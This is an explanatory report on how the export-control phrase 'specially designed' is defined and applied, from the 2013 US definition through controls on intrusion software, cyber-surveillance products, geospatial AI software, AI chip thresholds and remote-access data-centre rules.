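| (b)(1) Earlier ruling | Items that an official ruling has placed outside the list, or in an entry that does not use "specially designed" | The ruling |
| (b)(2) Simple hardware | Fasteners, washers, spacers, insulators, grommets, bushings, springs, wire and solder, whatever their form or fit | The nature of the product |
| (b)(3) Equivalence | Items with the same function and performance, and the same or equivalent form and fit, as one used in an unlisted or lightly controlled product that is or was in production | A comparison of the two items |
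| (b)(4) Developed for both | Items whose developer knew that they would serve listed products and also unlisted or lightly controlled ones | Development documents |
| (b)(5) General purpose | Items whose developer did not know of a use in any particular product or type of product | Development documents |
| (b)(6) Developed for uncontrolled uses | Items whose developer knew that they would serve only unlisted products, or a mixture of unlisted and lightly controlled ones | Development documents |

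Under the hardware release in the American definition, a spring is not specially designed even if it was developed for a rifle, whereas the British rifle entry would ordinarily be read to cover it. BIS gave up control of some custom-made springs in exchange for a rule that people can apply without technical training.

The equivalence release can release a part from control even if its origin is purely military. BIS gave the example of a radiator that a company designed in the 1980s for large military transport vehicles. The price later fell, and a manufacturer used the same radiator in a civilian fire truck that went into production in 2010. Once the truck was in production, the radiator no longer counted as specially designed for the military vehicle. BIS reasoned that if such a radiator were dangerous enough to control anyway, it should be on the list by name.

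The general-purpose release addresses the problem of the switch and the tank. Catalogue electronics are the standard example, because their makers design them for whatever equipment a customer has in mind. A developer who knows even the "type" of product a part is for cannot use this release. A company that develops a valve for aircraft in general would therefore have to show that it had both military and civil aircraft in mind and rely on (b)(4) instead.

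To use any of the last three releases, an exporter must have documents from the time of development that together establish what the developer knew. These may be contracts, marketing plans, early design concepts or statements in patent applications. Engineers' recollections cannot replace them. The final rule added these documents to the records that exporters must keep.

The 2012 draft referred to a developer's "reasonable expectation". The final text uses "knowledge" instead, the same defined term that creates a duty to get a licence under the end-use controls in Part 744. In (b)(4) and (b)(6), however, knowledge of a civil use removes such a duty.

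### A bracket for two aircraft

Suppose a company makes a metal bracket for a military transport aircraft on the Commerce list, and the bracket also fits a civil airliner. Neither list names such brackets, so the company checks the clause on parts "specially designed" for the military aircraft.

The bracket is a part for use in a listed aircraft, so (a)(2) covers it. No official has ruled on it, and it is not one of the simple hardware items, so the next question is whether any civil aircraft in production uses it. If one does, the equivalence release applies, because ordinary civil airliners are only lightly controlled. The exporter needs no evidence of what the designer intended.

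This release fails if the bracket fits the airliner but no airline or manufacturer has ever installed it, because the text requires actual use in an uncontrolled product. The company must then look in its files. A design brief from the project's first months that names both aircraft would release the bracket under (b)(4). If those files mention only the military customer, or no longer exist, the bracket stays controlled.

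Whether the release applies can depend on small differences between versions of a part. If the military bracket's bolt holes are in a different place only because the airframe's are, its form is still "equivalent" and the release applies. If the military bracket is thicker so that it can carry heavier loads, its performance differs and the release does not apply. Peter Jeydel, a lawyer at the firm Steptoe who assessed the definition in Export Compliance Manager after nearly ten years of practice, describes a case between these two, a metal plate built to flex so that it will not crack and slip out of position. The flexibility could be called a performance capability or a feature of form that keeps the plate in place. Jeydel thinks an exporter could argue for the second, but the regulation does not settle the point.

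A bracket released from the clause can still be controlled in other ways. Another entry might cover it because of its material or strength, and the end-use rules of Part 744 apply to it as they do to any other item.

### A remote control with no way out

An end item is an assembled product that is ready for its intended use, such as a ship, a computer or a milling machine. The releases do not apply to end items, so whether an end item is "specially designed" depends only on (a)(1).

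Suppose the maker of the garage door opener develops a remote control for industrial cranes and quarry gates. It has a range of several kilometres and strong coding, because a stray signal could drop a load on somebody, but it has no signals specific to blasting caps. The crane control therefore has two of the three properties that the device in BIS's example had, whereas the garage door opener had none of them.

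The company can show that it designed the product for cranes, and its marketing plans may not mention explosives. If the product were a component, such documents could secure a release. For an end item, they are at most background to the question of whether its range and coding are "peculiarly responsible" for a capacity to set off explosives. Officials might disagree about this, and the guidance gives no number that would settle it. One might say that they are, because range and secure coding distinguished a firing device from a garage door opener. Another might say that the missing signals are the central property and that long-range coded control is now common in industry.

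Jeydel calls this wording "highly vague" and says it leaves a great deal to judgement. To apply it, an exporter often has to know the market for similar products well enough to tell which properties are special to the controlled use. An unaltered product's classification can also change as technology spreads, because coding found only in military equipment in 2013 may be ordinary in a consumer product ten years later.

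### The Lachman panel under the new definition

Applying the 2013 definition to the control panel from 1988 makes the reform's effect on evasion clearer. The panel was a control for use with a listed press, so (a)(2) would catch it. But its developer knew that it would run an unlisted 4.9-inch press and, later, a larger listed one, which is very close to the situation in (b)(4). Subilia's letter about future expansion, which helped to convict him, would now be a development document showing that the panel had both uses.

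Prosecutors could argue that the small press was a pretext and that the company had developed the panel only for the large one. They could also use the missile end-use rule, which did not exist in 1988, if they could prove that the seller knew of a missile project. But the wording of the release would give the defendants a respectable case, whereas they had none under the 2004 judgment. Judge Dyk objected to exclusive use because a company could escape control by designing a product for both permitted and prohibited uses. The definition now allows this for parts, provided that the company keeps its records.

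BIS's reasoning about the radiator also applies here. If a part with both uses is dangerous, officials should list it by name or by parameter, and then its origin no longer matters. This policy is coherent, but it works only for parts that officials know about, and design clauses were written because nobody could name all the parts in advance.

The definition also partly addresses ION's complaint about consistency, since BIS kept both readings but gave each its own class of product. For parts, the definition comes close to the exclusive-use reading, because evidence of genuine civil development is enough for release. For end items it follows Lachman, so a product with several uses can still be specially designed for the controlled one.

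### How much more predictable it became

The definition did settle many ordinary cases. A company that makes bolts, or supplies the same pump to civil and military customers, can usually tell from its own records whether its product is "specially designed". Earlier official rulings in an exporter's favour remain valid within limits. Two competitors who work through the same sequence of yes-or-no questions are more likely to agree than two who each rely on a "natural" meaning of the term. Even a modest gain in agreement was useful, because BIS expected the items moving from the Munitions List to bring it about 30,000 more licence applications a year.

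The definition helped less with what exporters had most wanted, which was to classify their own products. BIS said in 2012 that companies should be able to do this with confidence and without asking the government. About ten years later, Jeydel was still advising exporters that it would often be prudent to request an official classification when the rules were ambiguous. In his experience, BIS often accepts a well-argued proposal. This helps firms with a specialist lawyer more than the small businesses that the definition was meant to spare that expense.

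The reliance on documents also favours some exporters over others. A manufacturer that knows the rules can easily record a civil market for a new part on the first day of the project. The documents must support the claim *in their totality*, which gives officials some protection against a token sentence in a marketing plan, but officials have to find the contrary evidence. A distributor who buys the same part can use only the first three releases unless the manufacturer shares its files, and so may have to treat the part as controlled even though the manufacturer could export it freely.

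BIS wanted to avoid having to find out what a part's original designer intended, and it partly succeeded. Under the 2012 proposal, nobody would have to establish that intent, as prosecutors had to in Lachman, but an exporter who could prove it might use it to get a part released from control. This makes the controls easier to enforce. It also means that an old part with no surviving records and no civil equivalent remains controlled, even if its designer never had a military use in mind.

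### An American definition of an international phrase

In 2012 the missile regime was the only one of the four main export control regimes that defined "specially designed", so BIS concluded that it could adopt its own definition as long as it did not conflict with the regimes' commitments. A shared definition would have required the other members to agree.

Other governments would also find the American text awkward to copy. Four of the six releases depend on American categories or procedures, such as rulings by the State and Commerce Departments, or the tier of products controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. A government without an equivalent tier would have to decide which civil products are harmless enough to release a military part. The 600 series, which made a definition so urgent for the United States, also came from the way two American departments divided their work.

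A national definition can get American firms to classify parts the same way, but a manufacturer in another member country still classifies the bracket under its own government's reading of "specially designed." If that government follows the exclusive-use reading, the bracket may be released from control simply because it also fits an airliner, whether or not the airliner is in production or the manufacturer has a design brief on file.

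## What happened when design clauses were applied to software and computing?

Software is harder to classify by design than a physical part such as an aircraft bracket, which has few uses and usually has drawings that show what it fits. Programmers reuse old code in new programs, and the same routine can serve a spy, a security tester or an engineer repairing a server. Even so, since 2013 governments have written design clauses into controls on hacking tools, surveillance products, image-analysis software and AI chips.

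### Tools for breaking into computers

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control tools that work with "intrusion software". The United Kingdom proposed the control, according to Export Law Blog. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement* names FinFisher and HackingTeam, two companies that sold spyware to governments, as the kind of supplier the members had in mind.

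The text first defines intrusion software as software "specially designed or modified" to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. The software must also extract or alter data, or change the normal path of a program so that the program carries out instructions from outside. A note excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools and hypervisors, which run several operating systems on one machine.

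The list controls systems, equipment and software "specially designed or modified" to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. It also controls technology for developing intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. A spyware company would therefore need a licence to export the console that police use to run its spyware, but a researcher could send a captured virus to a colleague abroad without one. Officials who helped draft the controls said they had never intended to catch legitimate research tools, according to Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*.

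The computer scientists Bratus, Locasto and Shubina (2014) argued in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of "Intrusion Software" and "Controlled Items"* that the definition's wording covered such tools anyway. One example is Detours, a Microsoft library that rewrites the functions of other Windows programs in memory. Developers use that technique to debug and patch software, and malware authors use Detours to insert their own code. Microsoft's description of the library fits both steps of the definition.

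Their other examples come from repair and defence. Some servers have to run around the clock, so engineers patch them without switching them off. The patching tool must first find code that the operating system has placed at a random address to frustrate attackers, and in doing so it "defeats" a protective countermeasure. Researchers also write programs that produce working attacks automatically, because a working attack proves that a bug is dangerous and should be fixed first. These programs plainly generate intrusion software. Even the exclusion for debuggers is uncertain, since a judge might decide that the part of a debugger that diverts a program no longer counts as a debugger when it is shipped without the usual graphical interface.

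Bratus and colleagues concluded that an operation like scanning memory is too basic for anyone to infer an intention from it. The attack generator raises a worse problem for a design clause because its maker's intention is clear. Judge Dyk's test in the Lachman case asked whether someone had intentionally created a device for use with a controlled product. The developer of an attack generator and a spyware company both intentionally create tools to produce attacks. Design wording can separate a purpose-built tool from a general one, but it can't separate a defender's tool from an attacker's when both are purpose-built.

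The 2013 controls also missed some of the products that had caused the most concern. A companion entry covered large-scale internet monitoring systems, but only if they could also map relationships between people from intercepted content. Access Now, a digital rights group, saw no sign that the new language would cover the inspection equipment and lawful interception systems whose export to repressive governments had repeatedly caused controversy.

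### The American proposal and its withdrawal

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed to require a licence for exporting these items to every country except Canada. It confirmed the researchers' reading by naming network penetration testing products, which attack a client's network, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Applicants would have had to hand over sections of source code on request. Officials would by default have refused licences for products that supported rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker.

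The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected to soften the effect by issuing broad licences to certain users and destinations. This did not reassure industry, and the proposal drew almost 300 comments. According to BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021), commenters argued that the entries covered more than intended and burdened legitimate trade, and that the control on technology could cripple security research. The United States dropped the proposal and went back to the other Wassenaar members in 2016 and 2017 to change the text.

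The members published three significant changes in December 2017. They changed the loose wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", which describes more exactly what a spyware console does. They exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. They also exempted software that only provides basic updates and upgrades. Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, welcomed the changes in comments to CyberScoop, but SecurityWeek still called the wording broad and potentially harmful to researchers.

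None of these changes defined "specially designed". They narrowed the listed functions and exempted particular activities. BIS added similar conditions when it finally implemented the control in October 2021. Its rule created a licence exception that lets exporters send the tools to most destinations. The exception generally excludes government customers in a long list of countries and private customers in a shorter list that includes China and Russia. It also excludes any sale in which the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without the owner's authorisation.

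The owner's permission distinguishes a penetration tester from an intruder, and no design wording had captured it. BIS also gave some idea of how much lighter the new rule was than the 2015 proposal, which would have required a licence for nearly every destination. In 2020 American companies made 980 shipments under the existing entries that the rule affected, and 120 of these went to countries where the exception would generally be unavailable.

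### Surveillance products in the European Union

The European Union's catch-all control on cyber-surveillance items includes a design clause. Article 5 covers unlisted items that may be intended for repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. Article 2 limits cyber-surveillance items to dual-use items "specially designed" for the covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. The control therefore applies only if the item was specially designed for covert surveillance and the customer may intend to use it for such repression or violations.

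A draft of the official guidelines treated an item as specially designed if it was "at least suitable" for covert surveillance. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a technology industry association, objected that this lowered the threshold and departed from normal export practice. The objection was reasonable, because even an ordinary network analyser is suitable for surveillance.

The final text, the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), requires covert surveillance to have been the "main purpose" of the product's development and design, but the product may have other uses. This matches the middle reading of the nuclear phrase, under which an item must be designed mainly for nuclear use. Products for billing, marketing, user satisfaction or network security fall outside the definition.

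The guidelines are less definite about AI. A camera that films a public square is not a cyber-surveillance item, because it does not take data from an information system, but a complete system that combines cameras with AI might be one. Facial recognition software that analyses stored video "could" be one too, and exporters must examine carefully whether it was specially designed for covert surveillance. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, doubted that software fed by visible street cameras could meet the word "covert". The guidelines partly address this doubt, since surveillance can count as covert if someone diverts the footage to a purpose that the people filmed do not know about. But the definition depends on what the developer designed the software for, rather than what the operator does with the footage.

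Suppose a company develops facial recognition to unlock phones, and a foreign secret police force orders the same software to identify protesters from video. Even if the company knows the plan, Article 5 does not apply, because covert surveillance was not the software's main purpose. Article 4, which covers weapons, has no design clause, so a seller who knows that a common water pump is for a bomb programme must report it. The design clause in Article 5 spares thousands of router and software companies from assessing their customers' human rights records, but it also removes the catch-all's main advantage, its ability to reach ordinary goods.

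A company that adapts its software for the police is in a weaker position, because the adapted version might count as a separate product with a new main purpose. The guidelines also list marketing an item for covert surveillance as a red flag, so a brochure can count against the seller. The seller can remove that piece of evidence by changing the marketing and leaving the product as it is.

The guidelines also say that an exporter is "aware" of a prohibited use when it has "positive knowledge" of the intended misuse. A theoretical risk is not enough, but the exporter must also have taken steps to find out whether misuse is intended. SIPRI reported in October 2024 that authorities had so far made limited use of the control, probably in part because exporters did not know how to apply it. Businesses had asked for worked examples, but the guidelines contain no case studies.

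### Software for training one kind of network

In January 2020, the US Bureau of Industry and Security created entry 0D521 for software that trains a computer to find objects in satellite and aerial images. The rule, *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), required exporters to get a licence for every country except Canada, because officials had decided that such software might give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justified the control.

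The entry covered geospatial imagery software "specially designed" for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI model that builds up its picture of an object from small local patterns. The software also had to do all of the following:

1. provide a graphical interface in which the user picks out objects, such as vehicles or houses, to collect examples with and without the object of interest
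2. adjust the positive examples to a standard scale, colour and rotation
3. train the network on the examples to detect the object
4. use the trained network to identify objects in new images by matching their rotational patterns.

The design clause usefully kept general programming libraries out of the entry. Such a library can train the same network, but nobody designed it specially for satellite pictures. The four criteria then narrowed the entry until it covered very little. A developer could avoid the first criterion by replacing the graphical interface with typed commands. Another could leave the examples as they were and train the network on many rotated copies, which gives a similar result without the adjustment in the second criterion. A third could use a transformer, a different type of network from the one in the entry, which became common in image analysis soon afterwards. As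 worded, the entry also didn't cover a program that only ran an already trained network, although a foreign army might find the finished detector more useful than the means of making one.

Such precise wording was probably based on a particular product. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2020) thought that a company had asked the government how to classify its previously unlisted software and that officials had decided to control it. The requirement for a graphical interface fits this explanation, since it is more natural in a description of one company's program than of a military risk. The law firm Paul Hastings, quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Recently Released Export Control Signals BIS Intent to Narrowly Control Emerging Tech* (2020), took the wording as a sign that BIS meant to control only small parts of emerging technology.

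The entry was also temporary, because it belonged to a series for items that deserve control but have no permanent place on the list yet. A classification in that series lasts one year unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extends it. *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) extended the entry for the second time, to January 2023. The United States had proposed the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement within the first year, but the members did not formally convene in 2020 because of the pandemic and held only limited discussions in 2021. To extend the entry again, the head of BIS would have had to publish a finding that the extension was in the national interest.

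The amendment history in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* ends in January 2022 and shows no such extension. The supplement still includes the entry and gives 6 January 2023 as the date the software becomes unlisted unless BIS has reclassified it or renewed the control. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* was the same in June 2026. The control therefore appears to have lapsed after three years, although the catch-all rules of Part 744 still apply.

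The hacking-tool and satellite-imagery controls show that drafters have to choose between wording that covers too much and wording that is easy to avoid. The 2013 hacking-tool control described basic operations, so it still applied as the technology changed, but it also covered the tools that defenders use. Because the 2020 satellite-imagery control described a specific product, it didn't affect legitimate users, and a competent programmer could have quickly worked around it. Adding criteria makes an entry less likely to cover legitimate tools but easier to avoid, because a developer can leave out any feature the entry requires.

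### Why not call AI chips "neural computers"?

The Wassenaar list already had an entry that seemed to fit AI hardware. Entry 4.A.4 (4A004 in the American list) covers "neural computers" and has no performance threshold. It defines them as computing devices designed or modified to mimic the behaviour of a neuron or a collection of neurons. Their distinguishing feature is *hardware* that can change the weights and numbers of the connections between its parts based on earlier data. In 2017 the members moved this definition into a note beside the entry, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes to 2017 Lists*.

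The chips that train most modern AI models do not work that way. A graphics processor stores a model's weights as numbers in memory and passes them through fixed circuits that multiply and add. Training changes those numbers but leaves the connections in the hardware as they were. The same circuits can also render video games. The definition fits experimental chips that build artificial neurons and adjustable connections into the circuitry, but these have played little part in training large models.

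Officials could have tried to read the entry more broadly, to cover any device that adjusts a network's weights based on earlier data. That reading would have covered laptops and phones, which can train small networks, and the entry has no numerical threshold that would exclude them. Rewriting the entry would have required the agreement of the other Wassenaar members, who include Russia, as Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* notes. These are the most likely reasons the United States wrote its own new entry for AI chips.

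The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine existing entries. These paragraphs identify products listed elsewhere that also meet the numerical thresholds for AI chips or the computers containing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (January 2025) refers to such paragraphs in the entries for neural computers and intrusion equipment (4A005). A neural computer that meets the numerical thresholds is therefore subject to the chip controls as well.

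### How the chip entry measures performance

The new entry is 3A090. Its main parameter is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length)

A multiply-accumulate operation, the basic step in running or training a neural network, multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of bits in each number being multiplied. Chips process shorter numbers faster, so multiplying by bit length makes the figures for different formats comparable. The highest figure is the one used. The speed is the chip's theoretical peak.

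Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, can perform about 330.3 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 330.3 × 8, or about 5,285. Many data sheets already count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so their figures don't need to be doubled.

The entry also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Jarred Walton, a hardware journalist, explains that this is meant to stop buyers from substituting large numbers of weaker data-centre parts. Under the October 2023 text, the stricter paragraph of 3A090 covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. A second paragraph covers some less dense chips.

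### "Designed or marketed" for data centres

Modern gaming chips are dense, so these thresholds alone would have covered many ordinary graphics cards. A note to the entry therefore excludes any chip that has a TPP below 4,800 and is not "designed or marketed" for use in data centres. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more are listed whatever their purpose, but the 2023 rule created a licence exception for those not designed or marketed for data centres, with advance notice to BIS required for some destinations.

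The logic was easy to get wrong. The RTX 4090's TPP of 5,285 was over the limit, and the new restrictions covered it from 17 November 2023. In October, Nvidia had told investors which products the rules affected, naming data-centre chips such as the H100 and L40S but not the RTX 4090, and TechSpot guessed that the card was exempt because it was a gaming product.

Nvidia then made a version for China, the RTX 4090D, with 114 of the chip's processing blocks switched on instead of 128. Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon' or H20* gives its TPP as 4,707, about 2 per cent below the limit of 4,800. PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* explains that Nvidia could sell it in China because it was under that limit. The RTX 4090D was roughly 10 per cent slower than the original in AI work and 5 per cent slower in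 games, but owners could recover the original's performance by running it faster than its rated speed.

That explanation leaves out half of the test. Both cards use a chip of about 609 square millimetres, which gives the RTX 4090D a density of about 7.7, well over 5.92. Without the wording about data centres, the RTX 4090D would have been on the list. The table compares it with the H200, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips.

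| Product | TPP | Performance density | Designed or marketed for data centres? | Within 3A090 under the 2023 text? |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | No | Yes, because of its TPP |
| RTX 4090D | 4,707 | 7.7 | No | No |
| RTX 4090D, if Nvidia advertised it for data centres | 4,707 | 7.7 | Yes | Yes |
| H200 | About 15,800 | About 19 | Yes | Yes, and it would be even as a gaming chip |

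The wording determines whether the RTX 4090D is listed, but it makes no difference to the H200, whose TPP is more than three times the limit. To sell data centres a chip the size of the RTX 4090D without it being listed at all, Nvidia would have to keep its TPP below about 1,950, well under half of what it may offer to gamers.

A seller can change its marketing much more easily than its chip, for example by removing the word "server" from a brochure or no longer courting cloud companies. Because the phrase says designed *or* marketed, new marketing does not take a chip out of the category if the company designed it for data centres. But a chip that was really designed for gaming can move in and out of the category as its advertising changes. The phrase does not specify whose marketing counts, which matters when a reseller advertises gaming cards for AI servers. It also does not restrict the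 buyer, who can fill a warehouse with cards that every seller sold for games.

The 2013 definition of "specially designed" does not help resolve these questions, because "designed or marketed" is a different phrase and has neither the catch nor the releases. An official who suspects a pretext has to look for development plans, sales records or physical signs, such as a card without display outputs. A dispute over TPP is simpler to settle, because a laboratory can test a chip's performance but not what it was marketed for. When the United States relaxed its policy on sales to China in January 2026, the rule covered the H200 and its equivalents only if an independent laboratory in the United States had tested each product's performance (GovInfo, 2026).

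BIS has since made it harder for chip designers to rely on their own description of a chip. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, factories that make or package certain advanced logic chips for designers that are not "approved" or "authorized" must presume that the chips fall under the stricter paragraph of 3A090 and are designed or marketed for data centres. A rule of 19 November 2026 narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based, and added an end-use control on data centres. The entry still contains the design wording, but for these companies the burden of proof has moved from officials to the businesses that say a chip is not for data centres.

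## How have end-use controls been applied to AI chips and training?

Entry 3A090 covers chips based on what they can do and, for some chips, on how the maker designed and sold them. Since October 2022 the United States has also controlled chips based on what the buyer will build with them or for whom the buyer will run them. The older end-use rules in Part 744 apply to weapons or military customers. Most of the newer ones define the end use by a quantity, such as the size of a computer or the amount of computing power a data centre supplies to companies from certain countries.

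### Supercomputers in China

The first of these rules, § 744.23, dates from 7 October 2022. It required a licence for certain chips and computers if the exporter knew they would help to develop, produce, operate or repair a supercomputer in China. Some of these items were in the least restricted entries of the control list and could otherwise have been exported to most Chinese buyers without a licence. By late 2023 BIS had extended the rule to Macau and the rest of Country Group D:5, a list of countries under US arms embargoes. The list has more than 20 countries, according to Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

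The EAR define a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and the space would hold about 400 large equipment racks. A machine counts as a supercomputer whether or not the exporter knows what it will calculate, so the definition includes a weather service's supercomputer as well as a warhead laboratory's.

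Nvidia's H200 can perform about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so roughly 1,500 of them meet the definition of a supercomputer. But developers train AI models mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and a chip can handle these very well with little 64-bit capacity. One example is Nvidia's H20, which the company built for China to stay below the limits in 3A090. It has almost no 64-bit capacity, and it takes about 4,500 of them to reach the definition's 32-bit threshold.

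Nvidia designed the H20 to fall outside the parameters for listed chips, but a large enough cluster of H20s would still meet the definition of a supercomputer. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, therefore urged BIS in *The H20 Problem* to block H20 shipments immediately under § 744.23. It described the chip as 20 per cent faster than the banned H100 at inference (running a trained model). In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the government now required a licence for the H20 because of the risk that the chips would be used in a Chinese supercomputer.

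### A threshold for model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published on 15 January 2025 and usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, put model weights on the control list for the first time. The new entry, 4E091, covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The threshold did not depend on a model's purpose or abilities, so a model trained with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations was not covered even if it was more capable than one above the threshold.

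The rule also created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, with quotas for many countries. It measured shipments by aggregate TPP, the sum of the chips' TPP. According to a law firm's summary on JD Supra, companies using one of the exceptions had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3,200,000 aggregate TPP or more, about 200 H200s.

Chip makers objected in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) that the controls applied to mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size". This was an argument for an end-use control, though the industry did not welcome the one that eventually followed.

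BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, the rescission removed entry 4E091 but kept some other provisions, including the worldwide application of US rules to advanced chips made abroad with American technology. The US control list therefore no longer defines a frontier model by its training compute. To control model weights, the government has to rely on the catch-all controls in Part 744 and on notices such as the June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

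### The policy statement of May 2025

On 13 May 2025 BIS put out a two-page document on AI training, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls* (2025). It describes three activities that may need a licence under the existing catch-alls:

- supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train AI models for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau
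- changing the use of chips that a provider already has, so that they now train models for such a company
- any support or service by a US person that may assist such training.

In each case the licence requirement depends on knowledge that the model "will be used" for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. As worded, the statement adds nothing to the law. A cloud provider that trains a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer has no such knowledge, so it does not need a licence.

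Lawyers nevertheless thought the statement could give a whole industry knowledge at once. It begins with a finding that access to advanced chips for AI training "has the potential to enable" weapons and military-intelligence uses in China and the other listed countries. The finding covers training in general, for any customer from those countries. A chip exporter that has read it can no longer claim to have been unaware of the danger, and prosecutors could cite the finding as one of the facts that the exporter consciously disregarded. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block, even describes the trigger as knowledge that the model has the *potential* to enable such uses, and nearly every capable model has that potential.

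This reading goes further than the definition of knowledge allows. The definition requires at least awareness that something is highly probable, not just possible, and a policy statement cannot amend a regulation. But a company deciding whether to ship has to consider more than its chances in court. BIS also warned that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for training such models even if they had broken no rule. It published red flags for AI chips on the same day.

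Chinese companies kept renting American chips despite the statement. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter that relays Wall Street Journal reporting, describes how data centres outside China continued to import Nvidia chips freely and rent them to Chinese customers. The Chinese company ByteDance was the main customer for about $2.5 billion of hardware that one provider, Aolani Cloud, owned in Malaysia.

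### Why renting was outside the rules

Export law had not covered renting chips over the internet because it regulates the movement of things, and the customer never receives the chip. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and confirmed this in 2014.

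Even before BIS issued guidance in mid-2026, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence to buy advanced chips, because the rules depended on where its parent was headquartered. Lawyers told the South China Morning Post that the guidance was more a clarification than a new curb (Liu, 2026, *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*). The subsidiary could still rent any number of these chips from a Malaysian company.

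### The data centre rule of November 2026

BIS closed most of this gap on 19 November 2026 with § 744.24. The press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.)

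The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) leaves the old position on cloud services in place and regulates the chips used to provide them. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre outside the United States that will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or with an ultimate parent there. The rule covers both direct and indirect access, so an operator cannot avoid it by renting to a reseller that it knows will serve a Chinese firm.

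"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is 95 of the usual eight-chip servers. The technical note reproduced by GOMSA (2026) specifies that the calculation must use the chip's speed on dense matrices. Manufacturers often advertise a figure twice as high, which applies to matrices where the chip can skip many of the zeros.

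Aggregate TPP is a rate and training compute is a total, so comparing the two thresholds requires a length of time. Dividing an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000 by 16 gives a peak of 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40 per cent of peak, which is typical for a training run, a cluster of this size performs about 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a year. It would need more than ten years to reach the 10<sup>26</sup> operations in the old weights entry.

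| Rule | Threshold | In H200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| § 744.23, supercomputers | 100 petaflops at 64 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet | About 1,500 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, advance notice of a shipment | 3,200,000 aggregate TPP | About 200 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, model weights (4E091) | More than 10<sup>26</sup> training operations | About 8,000 running for a year |
| § 744.24, data centres | More than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP | About 760 |

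The new threshold is therefore far below what a developer needs to train a frontier model from scratch in a reasonable time. BIS has reason to set it low because it also wants to limit the running of advanced models, which takes less computing power at any one moment than training does. A low threshold also reduces what a developer can gain by renting computing power just under the limit in several places.

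### Linked sites and later changes of use

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule counts the computing power of separate sites together if they are "linked data centers", meaning that an operator has connected them so that they share work and keep copies of the same data. Two data centers in different cities that each provide 400 H200s to Chinese customers would together exceed the threshold if the operator runs them as one system.

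The rule also applies after the chips have arrived. Suppose an operator in Norway buys 2,000 H200s to serve Norwegian banks, and a year later rents 800 of them to a start-up whose parent company is in Shanghai. Under the EAR, a change of end use or end user inside a foreign country is a "transfer (in-country)", even though no chips cross a border. The operator needs a licence before the start-up begins using them, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. The operator would not need a licence if the start-up rented only 700 and the operator had no other such customers.

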